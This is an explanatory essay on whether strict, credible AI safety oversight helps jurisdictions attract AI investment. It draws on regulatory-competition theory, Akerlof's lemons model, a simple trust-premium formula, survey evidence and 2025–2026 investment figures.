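# Can jurisdictions win AI investment by competing on safety and trustworthiness?

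## What does it mean to compete for AI investment on safety?

Governments want companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) on their territory, and they also write the rules those companies must obey. Many officials think these aims conflict, because every test, report or inspection costs a company money, and a company that can choose will settle where the rules are lighter. Other officials, along with some scholars and a few companies, argue that places with strict and credible supervision of AI will win business from places without it, because people hesitate to buy, fund or work on a technology they distrust.

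A jurisdiction is any territory that makes its own rules, such as a country, a US state or a bloc like the European Union (EU). A government practises trust-based positioning when it presents strict or credible oversight as a reason to invest in its jurisdiction.

### Who makes the claim, and who denies it

Spain's government has claimed that regulating AI helps the country compete. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would open its first Spanish office, in Madrid. The same day, the digital minister, Óscar López, told a conference on talent that the announcement vindicated Spain's decision to regulate AI (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *Óscar López afirma que “apostar por la regulación de la IA…”*, 2026). He said that regulation made the country more competitive and did not drive investors away, and that the aim in AI was now to be the most trustworthy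 rather than the fastest or the cheapest.

Competing on safety is supposed to attract investment in three steps. Credible oversight leads outsiders to trust the companies under it. Those companies then sell more, charge more or raise money more cheaply, a gain known as a trust premium. Other companies then come to the jurisdiction to get the same gain. This last step needs the most proof, because it holds only if a company has to be in the jurisdiction to earn the premium.

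Milder versions of the argument leave out part of the chain. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises EU lawmakers, urged Europe in *Apply AI Strategy* (2026) to make reliability and trustworthiness its defining strengths while others compete on speed and scale. Lee's *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, called trust core to a vibrant AI hub. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is narrower still. It recommends that middle powers, countries with far fewer resources than the United States and China, concentrate on critical and regulated uses of AI, where buyers care more about jurisdiction, security and reliability than about cost. A country could succeed with that strategy without attracting any American developers.

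Companies have offered little support for the idea that safety rules attract investment. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, cites Microsoft and IBM, which had both called for binding rules on AI. But a company can want binding rules for all its competitors without wanting to move to the country that has them.

Opponents of this idea object for different reasons. The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit* quotes the US vice-president, JD Vance, telling the February 2025 summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". President Donald Trump took a similar line before Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026, promising to oppose regulation that would stifle the technology, though Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) also reports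 his remark that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management. Google's objection is subtler. Its brief for governments, *AI Pioneers* (2025), promises "massive investment" to economies that support AI and recommends a skilled workforce, robust infrastructure and a supportive regulatory environment. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the European industry association DIGITALEUROPE, thinks rules matter less than both camps suppose. Tech.eu's *DIGITALEUROPE* (2026) reports Bonefeld-Dahl's view that Europe's ambitions depend on investment, procurement, adoption and scale, which lie beyond policymaking.

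An episode in 2026 came close to testing the claim. In late February, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused to drop contract terms that barred the US military from using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary then declared the company a "supply chain risk". DW's *AI* (2026) reports that Matthias Mieves, the digital policy spokesperson of Germany's Social Democrats, responded by proposing that Europe offer the company a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich, arguing that Anthropic's concern for the individual suited European law. In June, after American curbs on foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the EU to consider hosting the company. According to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, he had in mind legal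 certainty, market access, capital and a fitting set of values. Pröll wrote that the company "would not be constrained in Europe; it would be set free" (The Decoder, *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*).

Even sympathetic observers doubted the idea. Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, told DW that Anthropic depended on American investors, cloud services and capital markets. The writer Anton Leicht makes the same case in more detail in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*. A frontier developer (one that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its day) needs enormous computing power, and no group of democracies outside the United States can match what Anthropic has on order in that country.

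Leicht does think that allied governments could attract parts of such a company. *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* sketches an offer of government contracts, capital, competitive corporate tax, exemptions from copyright and data-protection rules, and permissive licensing for data centres. Little of this involves strict regulation. Earlier in the essay, Leicht credits Western democracies with regulatory predictability, which comes closer to trust because a company that has just quarrelled with its own government may value a state that does not change its policies suddenly. But predictable rules can be light, so a company moving for predictability would not show that strict rules attract companies.

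### Regulatory competition and the two races

Economists call it regulatory competition when governments set rules partly to attract or keep mobile companies and capital. The idea goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns that attract residents through their local policies. People who dislike one town's policies can move to another, and in theory the towns learn by trial and error which policies work best.

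In the 2021 article, Smuha applied this idea to AI and asked whether such competition was possible, already happening and desirable. Governments had announced a "race to AI", a contest to lead in the technology, and Smuha argued that this was setting off a race to regulate it as well. The regulatory race could be a race to the bottom, in which governments pursuing AI business leave people unprotected against the technology's risks, or a race to the top, in which they protect people appropriately while still securing the benefits. The "top" is therefore not the strictest possible rule, and Smuha notes that where a country locates it depends on its own values.

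Smuha checked five conditions that favour a race to the top. States must be free to make their own rules, which they were, since no international body could overrule them on AI. Companies and governments must be able to compare regimes, which was possible mainly for those who could afford specialist lawyers. Governments must be able to correct mistakes quickly, which is hard for the EU with its 27 member states. Companies must be able to switch jurisdictions cheaply, but Smuha thought the cost of moving staff, capital or infrastructure was unlikely to be negligible. Finally, one country's rules must not do much harm to other countries, an effect known as an externality. For example, a country that makes AI systems only for export, such as tools for attacking foreign computers, has little reason to restrain them.

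Smuha thought it "doubtful" that these conditions were present, and said the empirical evidence to settle the matter did not exist. Smuha nonetheless rejected the idea that a race to the bottom was inevitable, arguing that companies need customers' trust to sell AI and that customers will pay for AI they trust. The evidence for the second point was a study from the research institute of Capgemini, a consultancy, which reported that consumers were more loyal to companies with ethical AI and more willing to spend money on them. What consumers say they are willing to spend is weak evidence of what they actually spend. Smuha also cited a rebuttal by Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, who denied that consumers wanted an "ethical" smart toaster.

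In 2021, governments were competing mostly through non-binding guidelines. By the time of Smuha's follow-up for Verfassungsblog (2023), the stakes had risen as AI spread. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, adds that companies also take part in this competition and sometimes try to capture the rule-making. In Lancieri's account, governments and companies must trade off the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity, or only its legal form, to escape a rule, against the risk of fragmentation, in which rules differ between countries.

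### Four things that people call AI investment

A minister who announces "AI investment" may mean any of four things, and they differ in how easily they move.

Money for AI developers is the most mobile kind of AI investment. An investor in Tokyo can buy a stake in a Californian company without either of them moving. But the money goes where the developer is, so a jurisdiction can receive much of it only if it has promising developers, and it keeps them only if they can go on raising larger sums at home. Abbou told DW that finance for growth was the biggest problem for the 600 German AI companies in the association, and that many of them leave for the United States because of it.

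Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips. A company choosing a site for one needs electricity, land, permits and chips, and may have several candidates, but it can hardly move the data centre once construction starts. The data centre need not be in the same country as its users, and a developer can keep its headquarters in one jurisdiction and its computing power in another.

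Research offices and staff fall in between. An office is cheap to open and close, and a company may have dozens. Immigration law limits how many staff can move with an office to another country, and Smuha observed that public debate in many countries was moving towards tighter limits. The purpose of an office also matters. OpenAI said its Madrid hub would deepen its work with Spanish firms, developers, universities and public bodies, which suggests that the hub was meant more to bring the company closer to its customers than to move its research.

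Legal incorporation means choosing which jurisdiction's company law governs a business. In principle a company can change this without moving any employees, though Smuha points out that the law in both jurisdictions must allow the transfer. Frontier developers face a further obstacle. Leicht argues that if Anthropic became a foreign company, the US government could use export controls to cut off its access to chips located in the United States. Anthropic would also have to restart its plans to go public.

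Confusing these things makes the claim look stronger than it is. The Austrian proposal did not specify which of them was the goal, and The Next Web (2026) noted that Pröll's letter did not specify what form a European Anthropic would take. In the same press release, López's ministry said that Spain ranks fifth in the world for greenfield projects, in which a foreign company builds something new instead of buying an existing business. That ranking covers foreign investment in general, so it is not evidence about AI investment.

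### Whose trust matters

Trust has to belong to somebody, and each group of people can reward a jurisdiction in a different way.

Customers can reward safety with sales. Teo compared AI with civil aviation, arguing that the industry could never have grown if passengers had doubted the thousands of standards that keep aircraft safe. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues that people will accept AI in the economy and the armed forces only if those who deploy it put safety first. If that is right, strict rules enlarge the market for AI. Local companies will not necessarily benefit, since customers who trust a country's rules can buy foreign AI there, just as passengers who trust its airports board foreign aircraft.

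Investors care about returns and about anything that could wipe out those returns, such as a disaster, a lawsuit or a hostile government. Anthropic said in its court challenge that being blacklisted by the American government could cost it several billion dollars. Safety rules reassure investors when they make such losses less likely, but worry them when compliance would cost more than the losses.

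Researchers have a personal stake in how their employers behave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned, warning that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Such concerns could in theory lead researchers to move to places with better supervision, but Lee reports that Coxon left the industry altogether. Abbou suggested a joint research laboratory in Europe as an alternative to moving Anthropic, to stop Europeans leaving for American firms.

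Voters reward safety at elections, whether or not it attracts any companies. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), justified oversight by calling the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority". The government has given investors a different message. In its *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, credited the government with "slashing burdensome red tape". The two messages are compatible, since a government can protect the public in one field and cut paperwork in another, but only the second is an argument about investment.

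The last audience is other governments, which decide whose standards to copy, whose tests to accept and whom to invite to negotiate. Singapore has long promised that all sides can trust it, and Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, thinks this promise is more valuable than ever to AI companies caught between rival powers. A good reputation among governments does not always bring investment, though. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) saw an opening for Britain and the EU to lead on AI safety as the United States withdrew, but also noted that the EU struggles to attract investment and Britain struggles to retain it.

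### Product rules and place rules

Suppose a country decides that AI models must pass an independent safety test. It can write the law as a product rule or a place rule. A product rule would bar anyone from offering a model to the country's residents until the model passes, so it would bind whoever sells into the market. A place rule would bar anyone from training a model inside the country without the test, so it would bind whoever operates there.

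The product rule already applies to a California developer with customers in that country, and opening or closing a laboratory there would not change its duties under that rule. The place rule would apply to the developer only while it had a laboratory there.

Product rules therefore have great reach but give a company little reason to prefer one location over another, because any trust that the test creates goes to every model that passes, foreign or domestic. Place rules can both deter and attract companies, since only companies inside the country bear the cost and only they can advertise that they work under its supervision. The strong claim that strict oversight brings companies in thus relies mostly on place rules, which, unlike product rules, a company can escape by going elsewhere.

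Smuha's explanation of how regulation spreads illustrates the difference, because it does not involve any company moving from one country to another. Country A adopts new requirements for AI systems, and its own companies learn to meet them. Companies in country B that want to sell in A must meet them too. This adds a cost that their purely domestic rivals do not have, so they lobby B's government to impose the same requirements on everyone. B eventually does, and A's companies have a head start because they absorbed the cost earlier. The mechanism requires A to have a large market that is open to foreign trade.

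A jurisdiction can succeed in exporting its rules without gaining any investment from it. Smuha calls the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, one of Europe's most successful regulatory exports, but also notes the complaint that it set Europe further behind China and the United States in AI. Whether or not that complaint is right, the law's popularity abroad doesn't disprove it.

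### What kinds of evidence could test the claim

OpenAI's Madrid office shows that a single announcement proves very little. López credited Spain's AI rules, while Brussels Signal's *OpenAI picks Madrid for first Spanish office as government hails AI rules* (2026) attributed the decision to surging demand for OpenAI's tools. Most of Spain's rules also come from the EU's AI Act, which applies in every member state and to outside companies that sell into the EU, so they can hardly explain why OpenAI chose Madrid over another European city.

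Comparing jurisdictions is more informative. If one tightens its rules and a similar neighbour does not, the later difference in investment between them is some evidence of the rules' effect, provided that researchers count developers' funding, data centres, offices and incorporations separately and allow for differences in electricity, capital, skills and market size. Researchers can also look for a trust premium, which, if it exists, should show up in what customers pay or in how cheaply companies under strict supervision can borrow and raise money. Companies' own explanations are weaker evidence than actions that require them to give something up, since a firm that opens an office has reason to flatter its host and a firm that is lobbying has reason to threaten to leave.

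Older industries have a much longer record than AI. California has set stricter standards than its neighbours for decades, Delaware has drawn companies from all over the United States to its corporate law, and financial centres have used the reputation of their regulators to attract business. Each case resembles only some kinds of AI investment. A company can change its legal home far more easily than it can move a data centre that needs a lot of power, so Delaware's experience is a guide to where AI companies might incorporate but a poor guide to where they will build.

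## When would strict safety rules attract a company?

Suppose an AI developer is choosing between two countries for its new laboratory. Taxes, electricity and staff are the same in both, but one country inspects AI developers closely and the other barely inspects them. Working in the strict country costs more, so the developer will choose it only if customers pay enough extra for AI developed there.

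### Why buyers won't pay for quality they cannot see

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") will offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars find that price too low and keep them, so the average car on sale gets worse. Buyers then lower their offers, and more owners withdraw their cars.

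In one of Akerlof's calculations, no cars are sold. Quality varies evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to buyers, so nobody will pay 1. No other price works either, because the cars offered at any price are worth on average at most three-quarters of that price to buyers.

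The quality of AI may be harder to judge than that of a used car, whose owner eventually discovers its faults. Economists call something a "credence good" if its quality is hard to judge even after use. In *AI as a Credence Good*, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) point out that a program written by AI may fail only in rare cases, and that wrong medical advice can seem convincing to someone who isn't a doctor. Safety against rare disasters is especially hard to judge, since a dangerous model and a safe one may behave identically for years.

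Akerlof listed several remedies. A guarantee shifts the risk to the seller, a brand name lets disappointed customers punish the seller by buying elsewhere, and a licence shows that its holder has met some standard. A safety regulator resembles a licensing body. It examines what customers cannot, so customers can pay more for approved AI if they trust the regulator. But Akerlof also observed that unreliable schools harm even their able students, because employers cannot trust the schools' judgement of them. Unreliable inspectors would harm a country's careful developers in the same way.

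Akerlof's argument also gives a reason to apply safety rules to every company in a territory. When buyers judge a seller by its group, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group rather than to the seller who provided it. If foreign customers judged AI by its country of origin, a careless developer could benefit from its neighbours' reputation while damaging it. A rule covering the whole territory would prevent that. India did something similar for its exports, and about 85 per cent of them were under some form of quality control in 1967. Akerlof cited this as a sign of how much quality varied, and did not measure whether the controls raised prices.

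Even a truthful certificate can fail to make a reliable AI model attractive if too few users understand it. Zhang and colleagues modelled two competing AI companies, either of which can build a more reliable model that is slower and costs more to make. A company with the reliable model can pay for a truthful certificate, but only some users can interpret it. The others notice only the price and the delay. Suppose reliability is worth 10 to each user and the delay is as bad as losing 3. If half the users understand the certificate, the reliable model seems better by 2 on average (half of 10, minus 3). If only a fifth do, it seems worse by 1. For some levels of cost, both companies sell the unreliable model, although society would be better off if one of them built the reliable one. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

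### The condition for choosing a strict place

The developer's choice comes down to whether the extra revenue from operating in the strict country exceeds the extra cost. It should go there if

q × s × p × R > c

where R is the company's sales, s is the share of buyers who care about safety, p is the premium those buyers will pay, q is the chance that they recognise the strict country's regime, and c is the added cost of compliance. The left side is the trust premium in money.

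The same strict law can attract a company or keep it away, depending on the company's buyers. Suppose a company has sales of 100 and added compliance costs of 8. Two-fifths of its buyers care about safety (s = 0.4), they will pay 15 per cent more (p = 0.15), and all of them recognise the regime (q = 1). The company gains 1 × 0.4 × 0.15 × 100 = 6, which is less than 8, so it stays away. If three-fifths of buyers care, the gain rises to 9 and the company comes. But if only 80 per cent of those buyers recognise the regime, the gain falls to 7.2 and the company stays away again.

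The formula assumes that the company can charge careful buyers more without losing the rest, which is easier when it negotiates with hospitals and banks one at a time than when it sells to the public at a single price. It also leaves out cheaper borrowing, the cost of moving, and sales that the company would lose if strict rules delayed its products. A company that gains 9 and pays 8 has only 1 left to cover moving costs and lost sales.

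The company's size also matters. Some compliance costs, such as testing a model before release, may be about the same however many customers the model has. If c stays at 8 while sales rise to 1,000, the company gains 60 even in the least favourable of the three cases, so it has a clear reason to come. A start-up with sales of 10 would gain at most 0.9. A strict regime with high fixed costs could therefore suit large companies while driving out the small ones that many governments hope to develop at home.

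### Can strict rules pay for themselves?

Some economists think that governments and companies overestimate the cost of complying with strict rules. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies into innovations that recover some or all of this cost, and sometimes more. This argument, known as the Porter hypothesis, assumes that companies overlook profitable improvements because their managers have limited time and information, and that a strict rule makes them look for these improvements.

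Raytheon, an American electronics company, had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this was impossible, but the replacement they found improved the boards on average and cut operating costs. Porter and van der Linde also thought that strict rules could raise p, since some companies charged more for "green" products, and that companies which met a standard early could sell their expertise when other countries adopted it. Selling expertise this way works only if other countries follow. They noted that American firms that learned to clean up abandoned waste sites under a strict federal law gained little abroad if no other country required such clean-ups.

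The evidence in 1995 consisted mostly of individual cases, and Porter and van der Linde admitted that no list of cases could prove the general claim. The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that the savings were tiny compared with the costs. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports their comparison for 1992, when Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution and recovered an estimated $2 billion or less.

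Later tests have not settled the matter. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined 103 publications containing more than 2,000 estimates of how environmental rules affect productivity or competitiveness. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect in either direction. Positive effects were more common in studies of countries, regions or states than in studies of firms, plants or industries. Cohen and Tubb considered this consistent with the hypothesis that strict but flexible rules make countries more competitive over time.

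Companies decide where to invest, so rules that benefit a country as a whole may not attract them. Strict rules can raise a country's average productivity by driving out its weakest companies and shifting production to better ones, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists among the possible effects of environmental policy. The companies that close do not benefit, and an outside company would need some reason to expect to do better than they did.

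Writers on AI have applied the hypothesis more confidently than this evidence supports. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Cohen and Tubb for the claim that strict but flexible regulation typically raises productivity, although Cohen and Tubb's most common finding was no significant effect. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the hypothesis to European AI law and quotes Lucilla Sioli, the head of the European Commission's AI Office, who expects regulation to stimulate innovation by creating trust.

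The comparison with pollution is also imperfect. Porter and van der Linde expected savings mainly because pollution is wasted material that a company has paid for. Tests that uncover false answers may bring a similar benefit, since an AI model that makes fewer mistakes is worth more to its users. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon mostly protect strangers, and the developer has no waste to recover. So c is more likely to shrink for rules on everyday reliability than for rules against catastrophes.

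### What could tie the premium to a place

Even if customers pay more for safety, a company may be able to earn that premium without moving. Suppose a developer can get the strict country's certificate while staying at home, at the same cost of 8, and customers trust the certificate equally wherever the developer is based. In the favourable case above, the developer then gains 9 and pays 8 in either country, so it has a reason to comply but not to move. If customers trusted certificates held abroad slightly less, so that q was 0.9 there and 1 in the strict country, the gain at home would fall to 8.1. The developer would then move only if moving cost less than the 0.9 difference.

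Some AI certificates already cross borders. Companies anywhere can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. In Britain, the national accreditation body, UKAS, approves the firms that check companies against the standard. In 2025 it was assessing 12 more applicants, many of which worked around the world. Britain could still earn money from the checking, because firms there can sell to companies that have no office in the country. In November 2024 the UK government counted about 524 firms selling AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI works as intended, with more than 12,000 employees and over £1 billion in revenue.

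For the premium to draw companies in, the strict country must offer something that a certificate holder abroad cannot get. Its courts are one candidate, because a customer harmed by faulty AI can collect damages more easily if the developer has staff and property within reach of a court that enforces its judgments. Securities markets have a version of this called bonding, in which a company accepts strict laws to convince investors that it will behave. But companies can often agree in a contract to use another country's courts without moving there, so courts attract companies only when customers insist that they keep assets where a court can seize them.

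Supervision is tied more closely to territory than certification is. A certificate records what an auditor found on a particular date, whereas a supervisor with legal powers can return without warning, question staff and examine a model during training. A government usually has these powers only over premises in its own territory. The host country's advantage would weaken if the developer's home government set up an equally good supervisor and customers accepted its work.

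Skilled staff also matter. A company that must test its models needs people who know how to do it, and they may cluster around a good regulator and its suppliers. But testers can emigrate or work remotely for a foreign company, so having many of them nearby is at best a temporary advantage.

A government can also offer companies help that is otherwise hard to get, such as confidential tests by public experts or a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with some of the usual rules relaxed. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports preliminary evidence that jurisdictions with proactive regulation of financial technology, including sandboxes, attracted more investment. The evidence gives little support to the idea that strict rules attract investment, since a sandbox combines supervision with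 relief from rules, and the same paper warns that strict control in advance could drive away capital and skilled people. But the evidence suggests that companies may value access to a regulator, which a government can reserve for companies on its territory.

### Why a regulator needs demanding users

So far we have assumed that the strict country's regulator does its job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models when a regulator would have reason to do so. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which people copy others who are doing better instead of working out the best move in advance.

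The model has groups of users, developers and regulators. In each round, one member of each group interacts with the other two. The user decides whether to adopt an AI system, the developer decides whether to pay for safety, and the regulator decides whether to pay for enforcement. A user who adopts gets the full benefit if the AI is safe, and a smaller benefit or a loss if it is unsafe. The regulator receives funding only if the user adopts.

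In the basic version of the model, regulators never enforce the rules. Their funding depends on adoption whether or not they enforce, so enforcement only costs them money. Heavier fines make no difference because regulators never impose them, so developers stop paying for safety. If unsafe AI is still better than none, users adopt it. If it does more harm than good, they don't, and the market collapses, much like the used-car market in Akerlof's model.

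In the first simulations, regulators earned rewards for catching unsafe developers. This produced a cycle in some runs. Enforcement made developers behave, regulators then found nobody to catch and stopped enforcing, and developers cut corners again.

They then let users see regulators' reputations and refuse any AI whose regulator was lax, so a regulator that neglected its work lost its funding. In one set of simulations, funding was worth 4 and enforcement cost 0.5. Once all users were discerning and all developers complied, a regulator was 3.5 better off if it enforced the rules. Developers had reason to comply because the punishment for unsafe work was 1.5 and safety cost 0.5. When the researchers raised the cost of enforcement to 5, a regulator would lose 1 by enforcing the rules, and the arrangement broke down. Discerning users could then end up with less than other users, because they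 turned down AI that would have been somewhat useful even without oversight.

This makes q more important than the location formula implies. In the formula, a fall in q from 1 to 0.8 cuts the premium by a fifth. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, if users cannot tell a diligent regulator from a lazy one, diligence disappears and there is no longer any reason to pay a premium.

The result depends on regulators being paid according to adoption, which fits a private auditor funded by fees better than a public agency with a fixed budget. Users in the model also know every regulator's reputation before they choose, and they cannot pick between AI systems. Developers cannot move abroad, and jurisdictions do not compete for them. The researchers acknowledged these last two gaps and suggested that later models include companies that relocate and regulators that copy more successful neighbours.

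### Do customers pay for AI they can trust?

Surveys find some willingness to pay for trustworthiness, though most of them concern privacy. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price and privacy terms. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data. The smallest of these amounts would add about 15 per cent to the price of a $20 plan.

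These choices were hypothetical, and the same people's past behaviour was less encouraging. More than 80 per cent were concerned about the use of their data, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant's maker trained its models on their conversations. People who do not know that are unlikely to know which government supervises the company.

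Zou also found that 76 per cent of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, against 41 per cent of people who had heard of it but did not use it. Zou could not tell whether using Claude led people to trust it or people who already trusted it chose to use it. Either way, a developer can apparently build a good reputation without help from a strict jurisdiction, and a developer that has done so has less to gain by moving there.

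In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with real money in which 610 participants could let an AI choose a more valuable basket of goods for them, but a leak of their data could raise the price they paid later. When participants knew that the risk of a leak was 30 per cent, it put off no more people than a lottery with the same odds and losses. When they knew only that the risk was between 10 and 50 per cent, 34 per cent of those sharing sensitive data used the AI, compared with 56 per cent in the lottery version. A regulator that measured and published risks might therefore increase sales even if it did not make the AI safer.

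Participants then bid for a label that would remove the risk in a second round. The highest bid that made financial sense was 15 coins, worth 30 cents, and the average bid was close to that. Erlei and colleagues took this as a sign that people will pay for verified privacy. But bids could range from 0 to 30 coins, so random bids would also have averaged 15. Participants also bid about as much to avoid the ordinary lottery. Finally, the label was perfectly accurate, unlike real labels.

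Trust may have more effect on how many people will pay for AI than on how much they will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents that handle everyday tasks, people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for such a service. Among those willing to pay, trust had no significant link with the amount. In the location formula, this suggests a higher s and an unchanged p. However, the survey measured trust in AI generally, not trust in a regulator.

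Usercentrics' *Over half of consumers will pay more for brands that are transparent* (2026) gives figures for both terms, though the company sells privacy software and so has an interest in high ones. In its survey, 52 per cent of consumers said they would pay more, by an average of 7 per cent, for brands that were open about how they used AI with customers' data. That would add about 3.6 to sales of 100. The German figures, 73 per cent and 9 per cent, would add about 6.6. Even if consumers did as they said and recognised every open brand, neither sum would cover the compliance cost of 8 in the earlier example, though a company with added costs of 3 per cent of sales would gain. The survey asked about a brand's conduct and did not ask whether consumers would pay more because of the country that supervised it.

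Businesses and public bodies ought to recognise a good regime more often than consumers do, since they employ people to vet suppliers, but in defence, at least, they struggle. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that several factors limit both the supply of and demand for AI assurance. According to a summary of the same name by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, buyers are confused about what the services offer, short of money and slowed by procurement. The accountants' body ICAEW noted in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that it was still unclear what good assurance should look like. Until buyers know, a low q will hold the premium down even among professionals.

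## Where does AI investment go, and do rules affect it?

If a trust premium were large enough to influence companies' decisions, it should show up in where AI money goes. One widely used count of that money ranks the EU first and the United States a distant second, but another, also widely used, shows the United States receiving more than four-fifths of the world total.

### Foreign projects and private money

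According to the *World Investment Report 2026* from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, the EU attracted about 30 per cent of the value of AI greenfield projects that companies announced outside their home countries between 2020 and 2025. This was the largest share; the United States attracted 9 per cent and India 8 per cent. Most of the value is in data centres and cloud facilities, though the total also includes AI software, cybersecurity and blockchain. The annual value rose from less than $50 billion in 2020 to almost $350 billion in 2025.

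The EU's 30 per cent share doesn't show that strict regulation attracts AI companies, or that they prefer the EU to the United States. UNCTAD counts only cross-border projects, so it leaves out whatever companies build at home. American companies build the most, and they were behind almost half of the cross-border total. Google's plan to spend $40 billion on data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas falls outside UNCTAD's definition, while its $6.4 billion plan for Germany falls inside it. Because the EU has fewer large cloud companies of its own, foreign companies build much of what Europeans use, which raises the EU's share.

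The figures also record announcements, not spending. A company may spread a project over many years, shrink it or cancel it. According to UNCTAD, foreign companies announced more than $90 billion of projects in France in 2025, across all industries, up from less than $30 billion in 2024. Yet the foreign direct investment that France received in 2025 fell by almost half, to $22 billion. Foreign direct investment also includes takeovers and transfers within companies, so the two numbers need not move together.

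The United States leads in private AI investment, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from HAI, an AI research institute at Stanford University. The report counts private investment, such as venture capital, in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The table gives its 2025 figures.

| Place | Private AI investment ($ billion) | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|
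| United States | 285.9 | 1,953 |
| China | 12.4 | 161 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 172 |
| France | 4.4 | 84 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 79 |
| India | 4.1 | 108 |
| Germany | 3.9 | 92 |
| All of Europe | 20.9 | 639 |

California received $218 billion, which is 76 per cent of the American total and 63 per cent of the world's. Stanford HAI warns that its figures for individual states are not exhaustive, but no plausible gap would move California from first place, since Colorado came second with $19 billion. The Chinese figure is too low because it excludes state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

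Europe had 18 per cent of the world's newly funded AI companies but only 6 per cent of the money. The difference comes largely from a few enormous deals. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 was nearly twice all private AI investment in Europe that year. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) puts such mega-deals at about 73 per cent of the value of AI investment worldwide. It also reports that IT infrastructure took 65 per cent of AI venture capital in Europe in 2025 but only 28 per cent in the EU's 27 member countries, an example of how a few entries can distort a total.

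The two counts differ mainly because money for developers and money for data centres go to different places. Texas, where Google plans to spend $40 billion on infrastructure, received only about $5 billion of private investment in AI companies in 2025. A government could therefore do well on one count and badly on the other under the same rules.

### Why companies build data centres where they do

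UNCTAD's explanation starts with physical needs, which include electricity, water, land, permits and fast connections. Companies often build near their customers because distance slows responses and some countries require local data storage. UNCTAD also lists market size, the presence of major technology firms, access to advanced chips and regulatory predictability. For the EU, it adds data governance, certainty about which country's law applies, and digital sovereignty (control over one's own data and systems).

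Several of these reasons concern rules, but none is the strictness of AI safety oversight. A law that keeps data in the country brings in data centres because the data can't be stored abroad, so it would work even if nobody trusted the government that passed it. Digital sovereignty does involve trust, since a European hospital may want its records out of reach of foreign authorities. But the hospital's trust depends on where the servers are, and a country could host them with few rules on the AI models they run. UNCTAD does not estimate how much each reason matters.

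France's boom in announcements came mostly from two AI campuses, one worth $43.4 billion from MGX of the United Arab Emirates and one worth $16.3 billion from Canada's Brookfield Asset Management. Together they made up about two-thirds of the value of all foreign projects announced there that year. As with OpenAI's choice of Madrid, the AI Act cannot explain why the investors preferred France to Germany or Italy. Brookfield also announced a $9.8 billion data centre in Sweden. France and Sweden are both large exporters of electricity, so energy, which UNCTAD emphasises, seems to explain these choices better than any difference in regulation.

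A rough calculation suggests that energy and chips would outweigh safety rules in these decisions. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on computing power in 2025, according to estimates in Stanford HAI's report. A location that made computing 1 per cent cheaper would have saved the company about $163 million, enough to pay for a great deal of safety testing. Rules could still change the choice of location if they delayed a data centre by a year or blocked it, but planning and grid connections are more likely to cause such a delay than the supervision of AI models.

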